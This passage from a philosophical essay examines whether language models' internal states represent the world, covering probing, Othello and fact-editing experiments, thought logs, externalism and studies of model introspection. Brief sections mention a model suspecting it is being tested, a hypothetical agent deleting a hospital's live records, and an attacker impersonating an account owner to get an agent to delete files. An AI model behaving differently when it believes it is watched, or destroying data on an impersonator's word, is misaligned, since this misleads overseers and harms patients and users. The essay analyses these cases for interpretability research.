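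This is compatible with the map being connected to the world. People mention neighbouring towns together because the towns are close, so real distances help to cause the word statistics, and a state that follows those statistics also carries information about the distances. The two 2026 papers undermine the claim that decoding a map from a model shows that the model has something richer than word statistics.

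A probe's score also means little without a baseline. In *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), a probe recovered the latitude and longitude of Manhattan intersections from a trained network with an R² of 0.99. The same kind of probe scored about 0.5 on an untrained network with random weights.

Even a good score doesn't show that the model stores positions as coordinates. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, tested models' reasoning about relations between things. Models with more than about ten billion parameters inferred unstated relations, even between things with made-up names. But they mostly stored links between pairs and combined them when needed, without placing everything in one coordinate system. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) found that spatial information in models was fragile and different spatial tasks relied on largely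 different features.

### Accurate prediction without the right laws

One might expect a network that predicts something almost perfectly to have learned how it works. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this with planets. They trained a network on ten million simulated solar systems to predict where each planet would be next, and its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. In the simulation, the pull between a planet and its sun followed Newton's law:

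F ∝ m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. A network that had learned this law should need only a little further training to predict the force.

The model did badly. Vafa and colleagues trained it further on examples of forces, then used software to find the formula that best fitted its predictions. The software found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One formula made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), so distance had no effect. The same method found the correct law every time when applied to a comparison system that was given the true masses, positions and velocities.

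In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to the way the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate token, so the network had to learn which intervals were neighbours. In a simplified version of the task, Liu and colleagues gave a network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. What it learned depended on how many past positions it could use. With only the last two, its activations encoded the gravitational force almost perfectly (R² of about 0.999). With a hundred, they instead encoded the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit almost perfectly, and the network's long-range predictions were more accurate.

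A probe for the force still scored about 0.9 on the second network, even though Liu and colleagues conclude that the network was fitting ellipses. The force and the shape of the orbit are closely related, so a network that encodes one will partly encode the other. A score of 0.91 for a world map could similarly come from a network that encodes something closely related to location rather than location itself.

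The training task also affects whether a network models its surroundings. Baumgartner, Burgess and Spens (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, trained small networks to move around a grid. A network that learned to predict random walks developed a system of coordinates, and by its middle layers it no longer relied on the list of past moves. Networks trained to produce shortest routes continued to rely on that list in every layer. Accurate prediction can therefore come from a model of the surroundings or from a shortcut.

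### Why a match of structure is cheap

Pavlick and Søgaard hold that a language model's internal states can represent things by mirroring their structure. The mathematician Max Newman raised an objection to this kind of view in 1928, in response to Bertrand Russell's claim that our knowledge of the physical world is knowledge of its structure. Newman argued that such knowledge would amount to almost nothing, because any collection of things with enough members has any structure you like.

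Take three cities, Lisbon, Madrid and Paris, listed from south to north, and three vectors that have nothing to do with geography:

A = (1, 0, 0), B = (0, 1, 0), C = (0, 0, 1).

Suppose we pair vector A with Lisbon, B with Madrid and C with Paris, and define a relation R that holds from A to B, from B to C and from A to C, and between no other pairs. R then matches "is south of" exactly. But we could do the same with three teacups, or with the same vectors paired with the cities in another order. If we may choose any relation we like, the vectors mirror the cities only in the sense that there are three of each.

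One could object that R is artificial and that researchers should consider only relations a network could plausibly use, such as distances between vectors. In this example, all three vectors are equally far apart, so their distances don't match those between the cities. But the problem returns if researchers use a flexible probe. Multiplying the three entries of each vector by 38.7, 40.4 and 48.9 and adding the results gives the correct latitude for every city, because those numbers are the latitudes. Different weights would give the cities' populations. For a fourth city with the vector (½, ½, 0), the first probe would predict a latitude of 39.55, which would be right only by luck.

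Researchers test probes on new examples because a probe with enough weights could fit almost any set of locations to the places in its training data. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes had at most 8,192 weights per coordinate, far fewer than the number of places, and they worked on places outside their training data. The match between the activations and the map is therefore not trivial in the sense of Newman's objection. But the activations might match the map only because they match the statistics of place names, which also match the map.

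In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams argues that a structural match between a system's states and the world gives those states content only if the system uses the relations among them and the match helps explain why the system succeeds at some task. If neurons differed slightly in colour, and their shades happened to mirror something in a person's surroundings, the shades would represent nothing, because nothing in the brain responds to them. A frog's brain might use the distances between its neural states, and these might happen to match the distances between some asteroids. The states still wouldn't represent the asteroids, because that match doesn't help explain how the frog catches flies.

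Williams finds some evidence that language models use relations between vectors. Merullo and colleagues found that when a model names the capital of Poland, it adds a particular vector at certain layers, which changes its answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector while the model was processing China moved its answer towards "Beijing". Adding the vector had no effect in 37 per cent of cases, so this is at most part of how the model names capitals.

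The condition about success is harder to apply, because a text-only model only takes in and produces text. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" now fails at naming the capital but succeeds at predicting what people write. On Williams's view of pretraining, a model with no other training has only the second task. Even so, it might use facts about the world to predict text. To continue a text by someone who is bad at geography, for example, it might first work out the right capital and then choose a likely mistake. Or it might rely only on word statistics. Researchers have to alter the model's internal states to find out which it does.

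### Changing the board in Othello

In a board game, researchers know exactly what a network would have to keep track of. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, used Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and each new disc flips any opposing discs that it traps in a line. A move is legal only if it flips at least one disc. The experiment had four steps:

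1. **Training on moves.** Li and colleagues generated 20 million games of random legal moves and trained a small GPT-style network to predict the next move. Each move was a token such as "A4", and the network never received the rules or a picture of the board. On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time. It did almost as well after training on data with no games that opened at C5, although the test included such games, so it had not simply memorized sequences.
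2. **Probing for the board.** They trained probes to tell from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong more than 20 per cent of the time. Slightly more complex probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time, compared with about 26 per cent for a network with random weights.
3. **Changing the encoded board.** They picked a square, say one with a white disc, and adjusted the activations until the probe classified the disc as black. They had to repeat the change in several layers, because later layers otherwise partly restored the original board.
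4. **Checking the next move.** Changing a disc's colour changes which moves are legal. They compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained 0.12 errors per case on average, compared with 2.68 if the predictions had not changed at all.

Li and colleagues also tried board positions that no sequence of legal moves could produce. The network did just as well, averaging 0.06 errors. It could not have learned the right answers from games that reached these positions, since there are none. This is strong evidence that the network computes its predictions from an encoded board.

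The linear probes failed because they were trained to distinguish black discs from white. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg trained them to distinguish the current player's discs from the opponent's, and the error rate fell below 10 per cent. The network therefore had a simple code for the board, based on whose discs they were. These categories suit the task because which moves are legal depends on whose turn it is.

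Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the training with seven types of language model and found that the models' internal states were closely matched. They regard this as better evidence than probing, and as a counterexample to Bender and Koller. But the models could match because they had all learned the same regularities in the moves. And when models trained on real tournament games had to produce two moves in a row, even those with no training beyond Othello made errors in more than a fifth of cases.

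Vafa and colleagues doubt that such networks learn the whole board. They trained one further to draw the board, and it often got some discs wrong, but the incorrect board frequently had the same legal moves as the real one. The network seems to have recovered just enough of the board to work out the next move. This is compatible with the results of Li and colleagues, who tested their altered boards only by checking the next move.

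It's also unclear what "the world" is in this experiment. Nobody played the 20 million random games on a real board. The position follows mathematically from the moves, so a network that processes the list of moves correctly can't be wrong about it. Cities are different, because a text can be wrong about where Paris is. The Othello network shows that training on sequences can produce a usable model of something the sequences never state, but not that such a model can be about things outside the text.

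### Moving the Eiffel Tower

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues altered a geographical fact in an early GPT model. They first looked for where the model stored such facts. They disrupted the subject's name with random noise so that the model lost the right answer, then restored one activation at a time to see which ones brought it back. Some of the most important activations were in the middle layers, at the last token of the name. The researchers then slightly changed the weights of one such layer so that the model answered "Rome" instead of "Paris" when prompted for the Eiffel Tower's location. The edited model also placed the tower in Rome when the prompt was worded differently, and wrote longer passages consistent with that location.

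Later tests found several differences between this apparent change of belief about the tower and a real one. Someone who came to think that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome would expect to see it on a trip there, and would answer "Italy" if asked which country it was in. In 2023, Cohen and colleagues tested whether edited models drew such consequences and found that they often failed to. The same year, Ma and colleagues found that edits rarely worked in reverse. For example, a model edited to say that a person was born in a new city might fail to name the person when asked who was born there.

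Other edits spread too far. After Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues used the same method to make models place the Louvre in Rome, mentioning the Louvre could make a model give "Rome" in unrelated answers. Hase and colleagues found that the search with noise also poorly predicted which layer was best to edit. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the researchers found where the model stored the fact.

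These failures suggest that the edit mostly changed what followed a particular name, without changing a general representation of where things are. They don't show that the model had no such representation, since an imprecise edit could miss it. More recent interventions have changed relations more systematically. Qin and colleagues found a small set of internal components that connected things to their places in a structure. Altering these components produced what the researchers call "false memories" and changed the models' answers in predictable ways. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) identified three directions in a model's activations that corresponded to directions in space. In all 100 test cases, moving an object's representation along one of them changed the model's answer about whether the object was above another.

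### Turning up the Golden Gate Bridge

In 2024, Anthropic tried a different kind of intervention on its model Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break the model's activations down into millions of features, only a few of which are active at a time. One feature was active for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English and several other languages. It was also active for photographs of the bridge, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on activations from text. When they held this feature at ten times its usual maximum, the model's replies mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations. When asked about its physical form, the model replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

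The photographs are good evidence that the feature doesn't merely detect an English phrase. Amplifying the feature shows that it can affect what the model says, but shows less about what the feature normally does, since the model never produces such high values on its own. The feature could also have this effect without being about the bridge itself, because amplifying a state that meant "the text is about the Golden Gate Bridge" would produce a lot of text about the bridge too.

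Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, adds that finding a concept is not enough to find a thought. If the concepts of killing and of humans are both active, a system might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even with a complete proposition, the system could take it to be true, have it as a goal, or suppose it for the sake of argument. A bridge feature has no truth value by itself, so it can't be mistaken about the bridge as a belief can. The Eiffel Tower edit comes closer to a belief, because "the Eiffel Tower is in Rome" is false.

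### Information, use and misrepresentation

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, from 2023, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding sets out three conditions for saying that a pattern of activations represents some property of a model's input. Each comes with a test:

1. **Information.** The activations carry information about the property. A probe should be able to read it off them better than a suitable baseline can.
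2. **Use.** The model uses that information to perform its task. If researchers remove it, performance should get worse.
3. **Misrepresentation.** The activations can get the property wrong. If researchers make them indicate the wrong value, the model should make the corresponding mistake.

The studies of colour and the first maps of the world tested only whether models' internal states contain the information. Gurnee and Tegmark also ran a small test of whether a model uses it. They found a neuron in Llama-2 whose activity varied with a work's release date. When they fixed that activity at different levels, the model changed its prediction of the decade in which a famous song, film or book was written.

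The Othello experiment comes closest to meeting all three conditions. Probes recovered the state of the board from the network, and the network's predictions depended on that state. When Li and colleagues changed the encoding of a disc, the network chose moves that would have been legal on the altered board. A random disturbance could also have made the predictions worse, but it is very unlikely to have produced the legal moves for one particular false position. The same standard applies to any proposed representation, including a probe's "true" or "false" label for a sentence.

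Even so, Harding's conditions don't settle whether a state represents the world or text about it. They test whether activations represent a property that researchers have already chosen. Williams notes that Harding is also willing to stipulate the model's task. If a state carries information about both rain and the word "rain", researchers could run the tests once for each. A probe might succeed at both, because the two usually occur together. An intervention doesn't automatically separate them either, because it changes only an activation, not the weather or the training text, and we see its effects only in the text the model produces. If the model starts to write about umbrellas, the state could represent either rain or the word.

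To tell whether a model's representations follow the facts or the usual wording, researchers need cases where the two differ. Williams suggests capital cities. People often mention Australia together with Sydney, but its capital is Canberra. Researchers could adjust a model's activations so that the relations between them fit the real capitals more closely, then adjust them to fit the most common word pairs instead, and compare how much each change improves the model's performance. If the model was trained only to predict text, they must measure performance by how well it predicts text, even where the likely text is false. If it was also trained to give true answers, they should count true answers instead.

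In 2023, Chen and colleagues trained probes to find latitude and longitude in two language models, then pushed the activations for a city towards or away from its real position. Pushing them away made the models much worse at naming the city's country, while pushing them closer helped slightly. But the experiment judged the models by whether their answers were true, although both had been trained only to predict text. It also changed only how well the activations fitted the real map, and did not test the effect of changing how well they fitted the statistics of place names.

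## What externalism implies for reading a model's thoughts from its weights and activations

A probe for latitude, or for the colour of a disc in Othello, tests for one feature that a researcher chose in advance. Chalmers has a more ambitious goal, which he calls propositional interpretability. He wants to describe AI systems by their propositional attitudes, as we routinely do when explaining people. These are attitudes, such as belief, desire and degree of confidence, towards something that can be true or false.

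In 1974, David Lewis posed a similar problem about people, asking how we could work out what a man called Karl believes, desires and means if we knew every physical fact about him. Chalmers starts from computational facts instead, which for a neural network include its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history. Engineers can know nearly all of these facts about a model, though nobody has ever known a human brain in that much detail. Working out a system's attitudes from these facts would produce a thought log, a running list of those attitudes. In Chalmers's sample log, a chess program has the goal of winning, judges with a confidence of 0.8 that moving its queen to f8 will win, adopts the goal of moving it there, and makes the move. No log could be complete, since anyone who believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*. A practical log might list only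 the attitudes active at the time.

Fact editing and probing can only look for propositions that researchers already have in mind, and sparse autoencoders mostly find single concepts. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a method closer to an open-ended log. One copy of a model, the verbalizer, describes an activation in English, and a second copy, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt vector is close to the original, so the description has to preserve information about the original. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (Dubach, 2026) reports that such descriptions showed a model suspecting that it was being tested in 26 per cent of transcripts from SWE-bench, a set of programming problems, and in under 1 per cent of real conversations.

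The descriptions are not yet a reliable record. Translating an activation into English and back preserves about 60 to 80 per cent of it, but *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that this score compares vectors without checking whether the description is true. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that the descriptions make false claims about the text the model is reading, and that more training doesn't reduce the rate of these errors.

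### Two models with the same weights

Better methods might fix those faults. But Chalmers also considers the objection that, if externalism is true, facts about a system's internals can't settle what its states are about. Better measurement of a model's internals could not answer this objection.

The problem is clearest with two models that are internally the same. Suppose that writers on Earth in 1750, before anyone knew the chemistry of water, produce a large body of text, and their doubles on Twin Earth write the same text letter for letter. An engineer later trains one model on each planet's text, using the same design, starting weights and document order. Training is arithmetic on strings of characters, and the strings are identical, so the two trained models have identical weights.

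Given the same prompt, the two models will also have identical activations. A probe for "water" gives the same reading on both models, an intervention has the same effect on both, and a verbalizer writes the same description of both. But the writers on Earth were writing about H₂O and their doubles about XYZ. If the models' states get their content from that history, the two "water" states are about different liquids.

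A method that takes only weights and activations as input therefore cannot identify wide content. It would receive the same input for both models and so give the same answer, which would be wrong for at least one of them. The environment determines which liquid a state is about, but the internals determine whether the model has a state that could be about a liquid and what the model does with it. A model trained on scrambled text, for example, would have no state that tracked talk of water on either planet.

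The example also assumes that the states are about liquids. If pretraining gives a state only the content that the word "water" is present, the two models' states have the same content, because the same word appears in both bodies of text.

Anyone who only wants to predict the models' replies can ignore the difference, since both models give the same replies to the same prompts. But the difference affects whether what they write is true. Suppose someone takes the Earth model to Twin Earth, and each model describes the area by writing "The nearest lake is full of water." The local model's sentence is true and the Earth model's is false, even though the two files are identical.

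The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (2013) gives a less exotic example: American and British English swap the words "chicory" and "endive", which name two salad greens that most people can't tell apart. If a researcher in Boston finds a state in a model trained on British recipes and labels it "endive", American readers will think of the wrong plant.

### Three ways to write the log

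Chalmers suggests several ways to accommodate externalism. One is to add facts about the environment to the interpreter's input. This settles the case of the two models, because the interpreter only needs to know which planet each text came from. Chalmers worries that the relevant facts may be hard to specify in advance, and that some may be unknown.

This requirement is easier to meet than it looks, however. An interpreter on Earth in 1750 could correctly log that the Earth model judges water to be wet, without knowing any chemistry, because the interpreter's own word "water" referred to the same liquid. The interpreter only needs to know that the people who wrote the training text and the people who will read the log use the word for the same thing. For most words, they do if the model was trained on recent human text. The researcher in Boston went wrong because the two groups used the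 same word for different things.

Another option is to log only narrow content, which internal duplicates share. On one account, which Chalmers has defended elsewhere, the narrow content of a concept is a function. It takes an environment as input and gives the concept's wide content there as output. The Stanford Encyclopedia also describes Dry Earth, a planet where people mistake holograms for a liquid and call it "water". The function for "water" would then include these values:

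| Where the writers lived | What "water" refers to | "That lake contains water", of a lake of H₂O | The same sentence, of a lake of XYZ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | H₂O | True | False |
| Twin Earth | XYZ | False | True |
| Dry Earth | Nothing | Not true | Not true |

Models trained on the same strings share the whole table, so narrow content is suitable for predicting what a model will do or checking whether two models reason in the same way. But we can't tell from the table alone whether a particular sentence is true. We also need to know which row applies, and that depends on the environment.

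A log also has to be readable, and ordinary words such as "water" have wide content. Chalmers therefore suggests a mixed approach, which uses environmental facts when the interpreter has them and relatively narrow descriptions when the interpreter doesn't. The log could use "the clear liquid around here" in place of "water". He thinks this would usually lose little explanatory power. That seems right for water, although "here" would have to mean the place where the writers lived, not a data centre.

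Replacing names with descriptions works badly. Suppose Luke has read only that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and he believes this, though it is false. If we replace the name with the only description he has, the log will list his belief as "the man who proved incompleteness proved incompleteness." That is trivially true, so the log doesn't show his mistake. A model that had learned a false story about someone would look equally well informed. We could use the description "the man people call 'Peano'" instead, but whom people call "Peano" depends on the world outside the model.

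### When safety depends on wide content

Suppose one copy of an AI agent runs in a test environment and another runs on a hospital's live system. They receive the same text and have the same activations, and both logs contain the entry "Goal: delete the records on this server". Because the two copies share their narrow content, testers can learn from the first how the second will behave. But "this server" refers to a different machine for each copy, and only one deletion harms patients. The hospital's engineers can look up which machine each copy controls. If the log replaced "this server" with "whatever machine my commands reach", the engineers could still predict the deletion command from it, but the entry would leave out the fact they most need, which is the machine whose records would be deleted.

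The phrase "the real user" is harder to interpret. If an attacker sends an agent a message that looks exactly like one from the account's owner, the log might read "Judgement: the real user wants this file deleted". The judgement is false if "the real user" means the person entitled to give instructions, who is the owner, but true if it means whoever sent the message, who is the attacker. The choice between these readings could therefore decide whether the agent counts as deceived or as correctly reporting an attacker's wishes. An investigator would also want to know how the agent treats a sender it has reason to distrust, which depends on its internals and behaviour.

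Dubach's figures similarly depend on outside facts. A model's suspicion that it is being tested is correct when it is working on SWE-bench but not when it is in a real conversation. Researchers can tell these cases apart, even if the activations are the same, because they know where each transcript came from.

More than one log might be acceptable even given every fact about the environment. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026) argues that if propositional attitudes are whatever best makes sense of a system, incompatible sets of attitudes may make equally good sense of it. An agent that deletes live records might want to destroy them and know they are live, or it might want to tidy up a test system and mistakenly believe it is in one. Evidence from inside the model could help choose between these interpretations, but it isn't guaranteed to leave exactly one. If more than one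 remains, the log would partly reflect the interpreter's choices. Externalism raises a different problem, because it holds that facts about the environment settle the content.

### Whether externalism prevents self-knowledge

Perhaps we could avoid the interpreter's difficulties by asking the model what it is thinking. People usually seem to know their own thoughts without investigating their surroundings. Externalism seems to threaten this self-knowledge, and philosophers have argued about it since the late 1980s.

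Michael McKinsey's version tries to show that externalism makes some knowledge too easy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out with Oscar, an ordinary speaker on Earth:

1. If Oscar is thinking that water is wet, then some condition holds in his environment, for example that water exists.
2. Oscar is thinking that water is wet.
3. So that condition holds in his environment.

If philosophers can establish externalism by thought experiment, Oscar can know the first premise without investigating the world. If he has ordinary self-knowledge, he can know the second premise the same way. He could then prove that water exists without looking, which is absurd.

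Many externalists deny that Oscar can know the first premise in this way. As Burge suggested, someone with no water and no community might acquire the concept of water by speculating about chemistry, so no thought experiment shows that thinking about water requires water. Others accept both premises but deny that they give Oscar any new reason to believe the conclusion, because he already assumes the conclusion when he relies on them.

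A language model can also argue, "I am thinking about water, so water exists." If Dry Earth's text matched Earth's letter for letter, a model trained on it would have the same weights as the Earth model. It would make the same argument, but its conclusion would be false because Dry Earth has no water. Any justification for the Earth model's conclusion must therefore include how its training text came about, which neither model can check by examining its own states.

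The other threat comes from slow switching. Suppose someone moves Oscar to Twin Earth in his sleep. At first his word "water" still refers to H₂O, but after years of drinking XYZ and talking about it with the locals, the word comes to refer to XYZ. Oscar notices no change and can't tell by reflection alone which of the two liquids he is thinking about, so he seems not to know what he is thinking.

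Burge's reply, now the standard one, is that a thought about another thought can contain that thought. When Oscar judges "I am thinking, with this very thought, that water is wet", he thinks that water is wet in making that judgement. If the inner thought is about H₂O, so is the judgement. After the switch, both are about XYZ. Oscar can't compare the two contents, but he also can't get the content of his present thought wrong in this way.

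The same reasoning applies to the two models. If each outputs "I am thinking about water", the word "water" has the same history as the state it describes, so both reports can be correct even though they are about different liquids. This reasoning also helps with Anthropic's verbalizer, which begins as a copy of the model it describes. When the verbalizer writes "water", the word refers to the right liquid if we read it in the language of the people who wrote the training text.

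But the reply covers only thoughts that a thinker is having now. Paul Boghossian objected that after the switch, Oscar might have forgotten nothing and still be unable to know what he was thinking before it. Something similar could happen if developers trained an American model further on British recipes until its "endive" referred to the other plant. If someone then asked the model what it had recommended last year, it could quote its old answer word for word and misunderstand it. Anyone who keeps thought logs should therefore record which version of the model each entry came from.

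Burge's guarantee is also very easy to satisfy. A model that outputs "I am thinking about water" will almost certainly have some state connected with water as it produces the last word, so in a minimal sense producing the report makes it true. This doesn't show that the model had any such state before it started to answer, or that the state affected what it said, and we would need experiments to find out.

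### Injecting a concept and asking about it

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a study first released in 2025, tested whether Anthropic's Claude models could report on states that researchers had put there. The procedure had three steps:

1. **Find a vector for a concept.** Lindsey recorded the model's activations after the request "Tell me about bread", for instance, and subtracted the average of its activations for other words.
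2. **Add the vector while the model works.** The prompt told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into it, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about.
3. **Grade the answer.** The model had to report an injected thought before mentioning the concept, name the concept correctly and stay coherent.

The requirement to report the injection first is meant to exclude trivial successes. Lindsey imagines stimulating neurons that push a model to say "love" and asking what it is thinking about. The model might begin "I am thinking about" and then say "love" only because of the stimulation. That answer would satisfy Burge, but it wouldn't show that the model had recognized anything. To say that it notices an unexpected thought, the model needs some information about its own state besides a tendency to say a certain word.

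At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, the standard versions of the models never claimed to detect a thought. The injections didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree can't explain the result. In one odd failure, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean was calm. Even in successful trials, it described feelings and sensations that the experiment couldn't check.

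In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into the model's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually said it was an accident. When he added the vector for bread to the model's activations from before the word, the model more often said the word was intended. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier internal states as well as the text of the conversation. Researchers could make it report its intentions incorrectly by changing those states.

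A model can pass any of these tests without the kind of knowledge that slow switching threatens. The models from Earth and Twin Earth would give the same answers after an injection of "water", and a grader looking for that word would pass both.

### Noticing a change without knowing its content

Burge's reply guarantees the content of a report because the report contains the thought it is about. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, and found that both detected an injection more often than they identified the concept. Qwen detected the injection in 53.9 per cent of usable answers at its best layer, but named the right concept in at most 13.9 per cent at any layer. Llama's best figures were 31.7 per cent for detection and 12.9 per cent for naming the concept. Neither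 model reported an injection in the trials without one.

Qwen's wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concepts, and 74.8 per cent of the 4,733 were "apple". When Lederman and Mahowald made the model say the right word beforehand, its identification improved more than its detection, which suggests that the two depend on different processes. They compare this to a theory of human introspection on which people notice that something is unusual and then make up an account of what it was. The detections also call for some caution, because under one of the better settings Qwen also claimed in 29 per cent of answers to feel as though it had hands.

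Some evidence suggests that models can also recover content. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected one of nine concepts into the earlier part of a conversation with a smaller Qwen model. The model reported the injection in 0.3 per cent of cases by default and in 39.9 per cent after reading a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The document also raised the information its guesses carried about which concept was injected from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, where the maximum for nine equally common concepts is log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the experiment doesn't clearly separate recognizing a concept from being pushed to say its name, which is also the problem in Lindsey's "love" example.

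Training strongly affects whether models report what they detect. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that Gemma3-27B detected 10.8 per cent of low-strength injections. After the researchers removed the direction in its activations associated with refusing requests, it detected 63.8 per cent, and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3 per cent. The researchers think that developers had trained the model to deny having thoughts, and that this suppressed correct reports as well as false ones. A model's report that it notices nothing is therefore weak evidence that nothing is there.

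### Whether the report is about the state

A model's report could depend on a state without being about that state. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever an activation was unusually large. The rule might be very accurate, but it wouldn't represent the activation *as* an altered state. The problem with tree rings therefore also applies to a system's information about itself.

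To test the alternative explanation, Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the activations alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some topic. If models were detecting interference with their internals, they should have responded differently to these trials than to injections. But Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had appeared to pass Lindsey's test, often reported an injected thought in these trials too. They also could not reliably distinguish the two kinds of trial when the researchers offered "manipulation of the text" as a possible answer. The models seem to have been responding to something unusual, whether it was in the prompt or in their activations.

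*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) avoided this confusion by keeping the text the same. The researchers injected a concept at one of ten positions and asked the model which one. Three models had average accuracies between 44 and 66 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. The researchers traced the answers to two small groups of components, one that influences whether the model reports a change and another that helps to select the position. When they redirected the second group's attention to a different position, that position became the most common answer. Zou and colleagues argue that detecting an anomaly in one's own states is a form of introspection if the resulting report depends on the anomaly through an internal route and doesn't just put the injected concept into words.

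That is a reasonable use of the word, but a thought log would need something stronger. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered one of nine sentences inside OLMo 3, a 32-billion-parameter model, at several stages of its training. Early in training, a linear probe could identify the altered sentence 98.3 per cent of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance. By the end of basic training, the probe scored 99.1 per cent and the model 89.6. Before training, when the weights were random, the probe scored 37.2 per cent, while guessing would score about 11 per cent. An injection leaves a trace that is easy to read, so a model could learn to do a task of this kind by reporting the trace, without being able to report much else about itself.

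Song, Lederman and colleagues propose in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that introspection should be more reliable than any method available to an outsider that takes as little computation. Rubin and colleagues' model does poorly by that standard because an outsider with a simple probe does better, although the probe had the advantage of 288 labelled examples.

The gap can also remain in a fully trained model. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) reports that injecting states associated with pain changed models' behaviour, and that a probe could still detect the states at the point where the models formed their answers. Models could also learn to name the states without error. But when the researchers simply asked, the models reported the states no more often than in matched control trials, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points.

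## Tests for belief inside the model

A state inside a model can be about something without being a belief. As Chalmers noted, a system can also want or merely suppose that something is so. If researchers find a state with the content that it is raining in Bergen, the model might be treating this as a fact, continuing a story about a rainy day there, or quoting an unreliable forecaster. To call the state a belief, researchers would have to show that the model takes its content to be true.

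*Belief–Reality Separation Lives in Routing over a Shared Value Slot* describes tests on three language models in which a character's belief differs from reality. The models stored a value such as "blue" in the same form whether it belonged to the character's belief or to reality, and a separate mechanism selected which value to use in the answer. Moving a stored value from one side to the other shifted the answer 87 to 95 per cent of the way. A probe that finds "blue" therefore doesn't show whether the model takes the thing to be blue or is tracking a character's mistaken belief.

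### Reasons for looking inside

We usually find out what people believe by asking them and watching what they do. The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that these methods work badly for language models. A model may give whatever answers its training rewarded, and its behaviour consists almost entirely of text. The point about text is weaker now that many models run programs and use tools. But an agent's actions also depend on its goals, which are no easier to observe than its beliefs.

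Economists can get honest reports from people by paying them according to a scoring rule. Someone announces a probability x for a claim and receives $1 − (1 − x)² if the claim is true and $1 − x² if it is false. The expected payment is highest when x matches the person's actual confidence. For example, a person who is 70 per cent confident can expect 79 cents by announcing 0.7 but only 70 cents by announcing 1. A language model can't receive the money, and it is unclear whether it would care about it.

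Researchers can change any activation in a model and run the same input again without the first run affecting the second. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore recommend looking for an internal mark of truth. The model would mark a sentence as true or false, or with some degree of confidence, and then use that mark to determine its output. Finding such a mark would be useful if, for example, a model interviewed job candidates and an employer wanted to know whether the reasons it gave had produced its recommendations.

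Murray Shanahan has argued that there is no mark of belief to find inside a bare language model, because it only predicts sequences of words. This argument commits what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy, which is to deny that a system has a capacity just because its workings can be described in simpler terms. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that evolution selected people for leaving descendants, and that we track the truth about many things as a means to that end.

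Tracking truth could help a model predict text because falsehoods tend to occur together. Someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to add that the Earth is flat. A model that registered the first claim as false could therefore give the second a higher probability. But it might do just as well by registering that the writer sounds like a conspiracy theorist, so the argument shows only that tracking truth would be useful.

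### Four requirements

Herrmann and Levinstein set out four requirements for a belief-like representation, an internal state that tracks truth and guides output as a belief would. They don't claim that a system with such a state has a mind. A state can meet each requirement to a greater or lesser degree.

The first is *accuracy*. What researchers decode from the state should mostly be true on subjects the model can be expected to know about. They can test this with settled statements such as "Paris is in France". A state that only registered whether a sentence contained "not" would fail, because it would match the truth only about half the time on a balanced set. Accuracy is required because true beliefs should help explain why the model performs well. The requirement doesn't cover claims such as "humans have free will", which nobody could label with confidence.

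The second is *coherence*. The decoded values should be logically consistent and not depend on wording. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same value as "The dog is to the left of the cup", and the opposite value from its negation. Researchers can run this test without knowing which sentences are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should still add up to 1.

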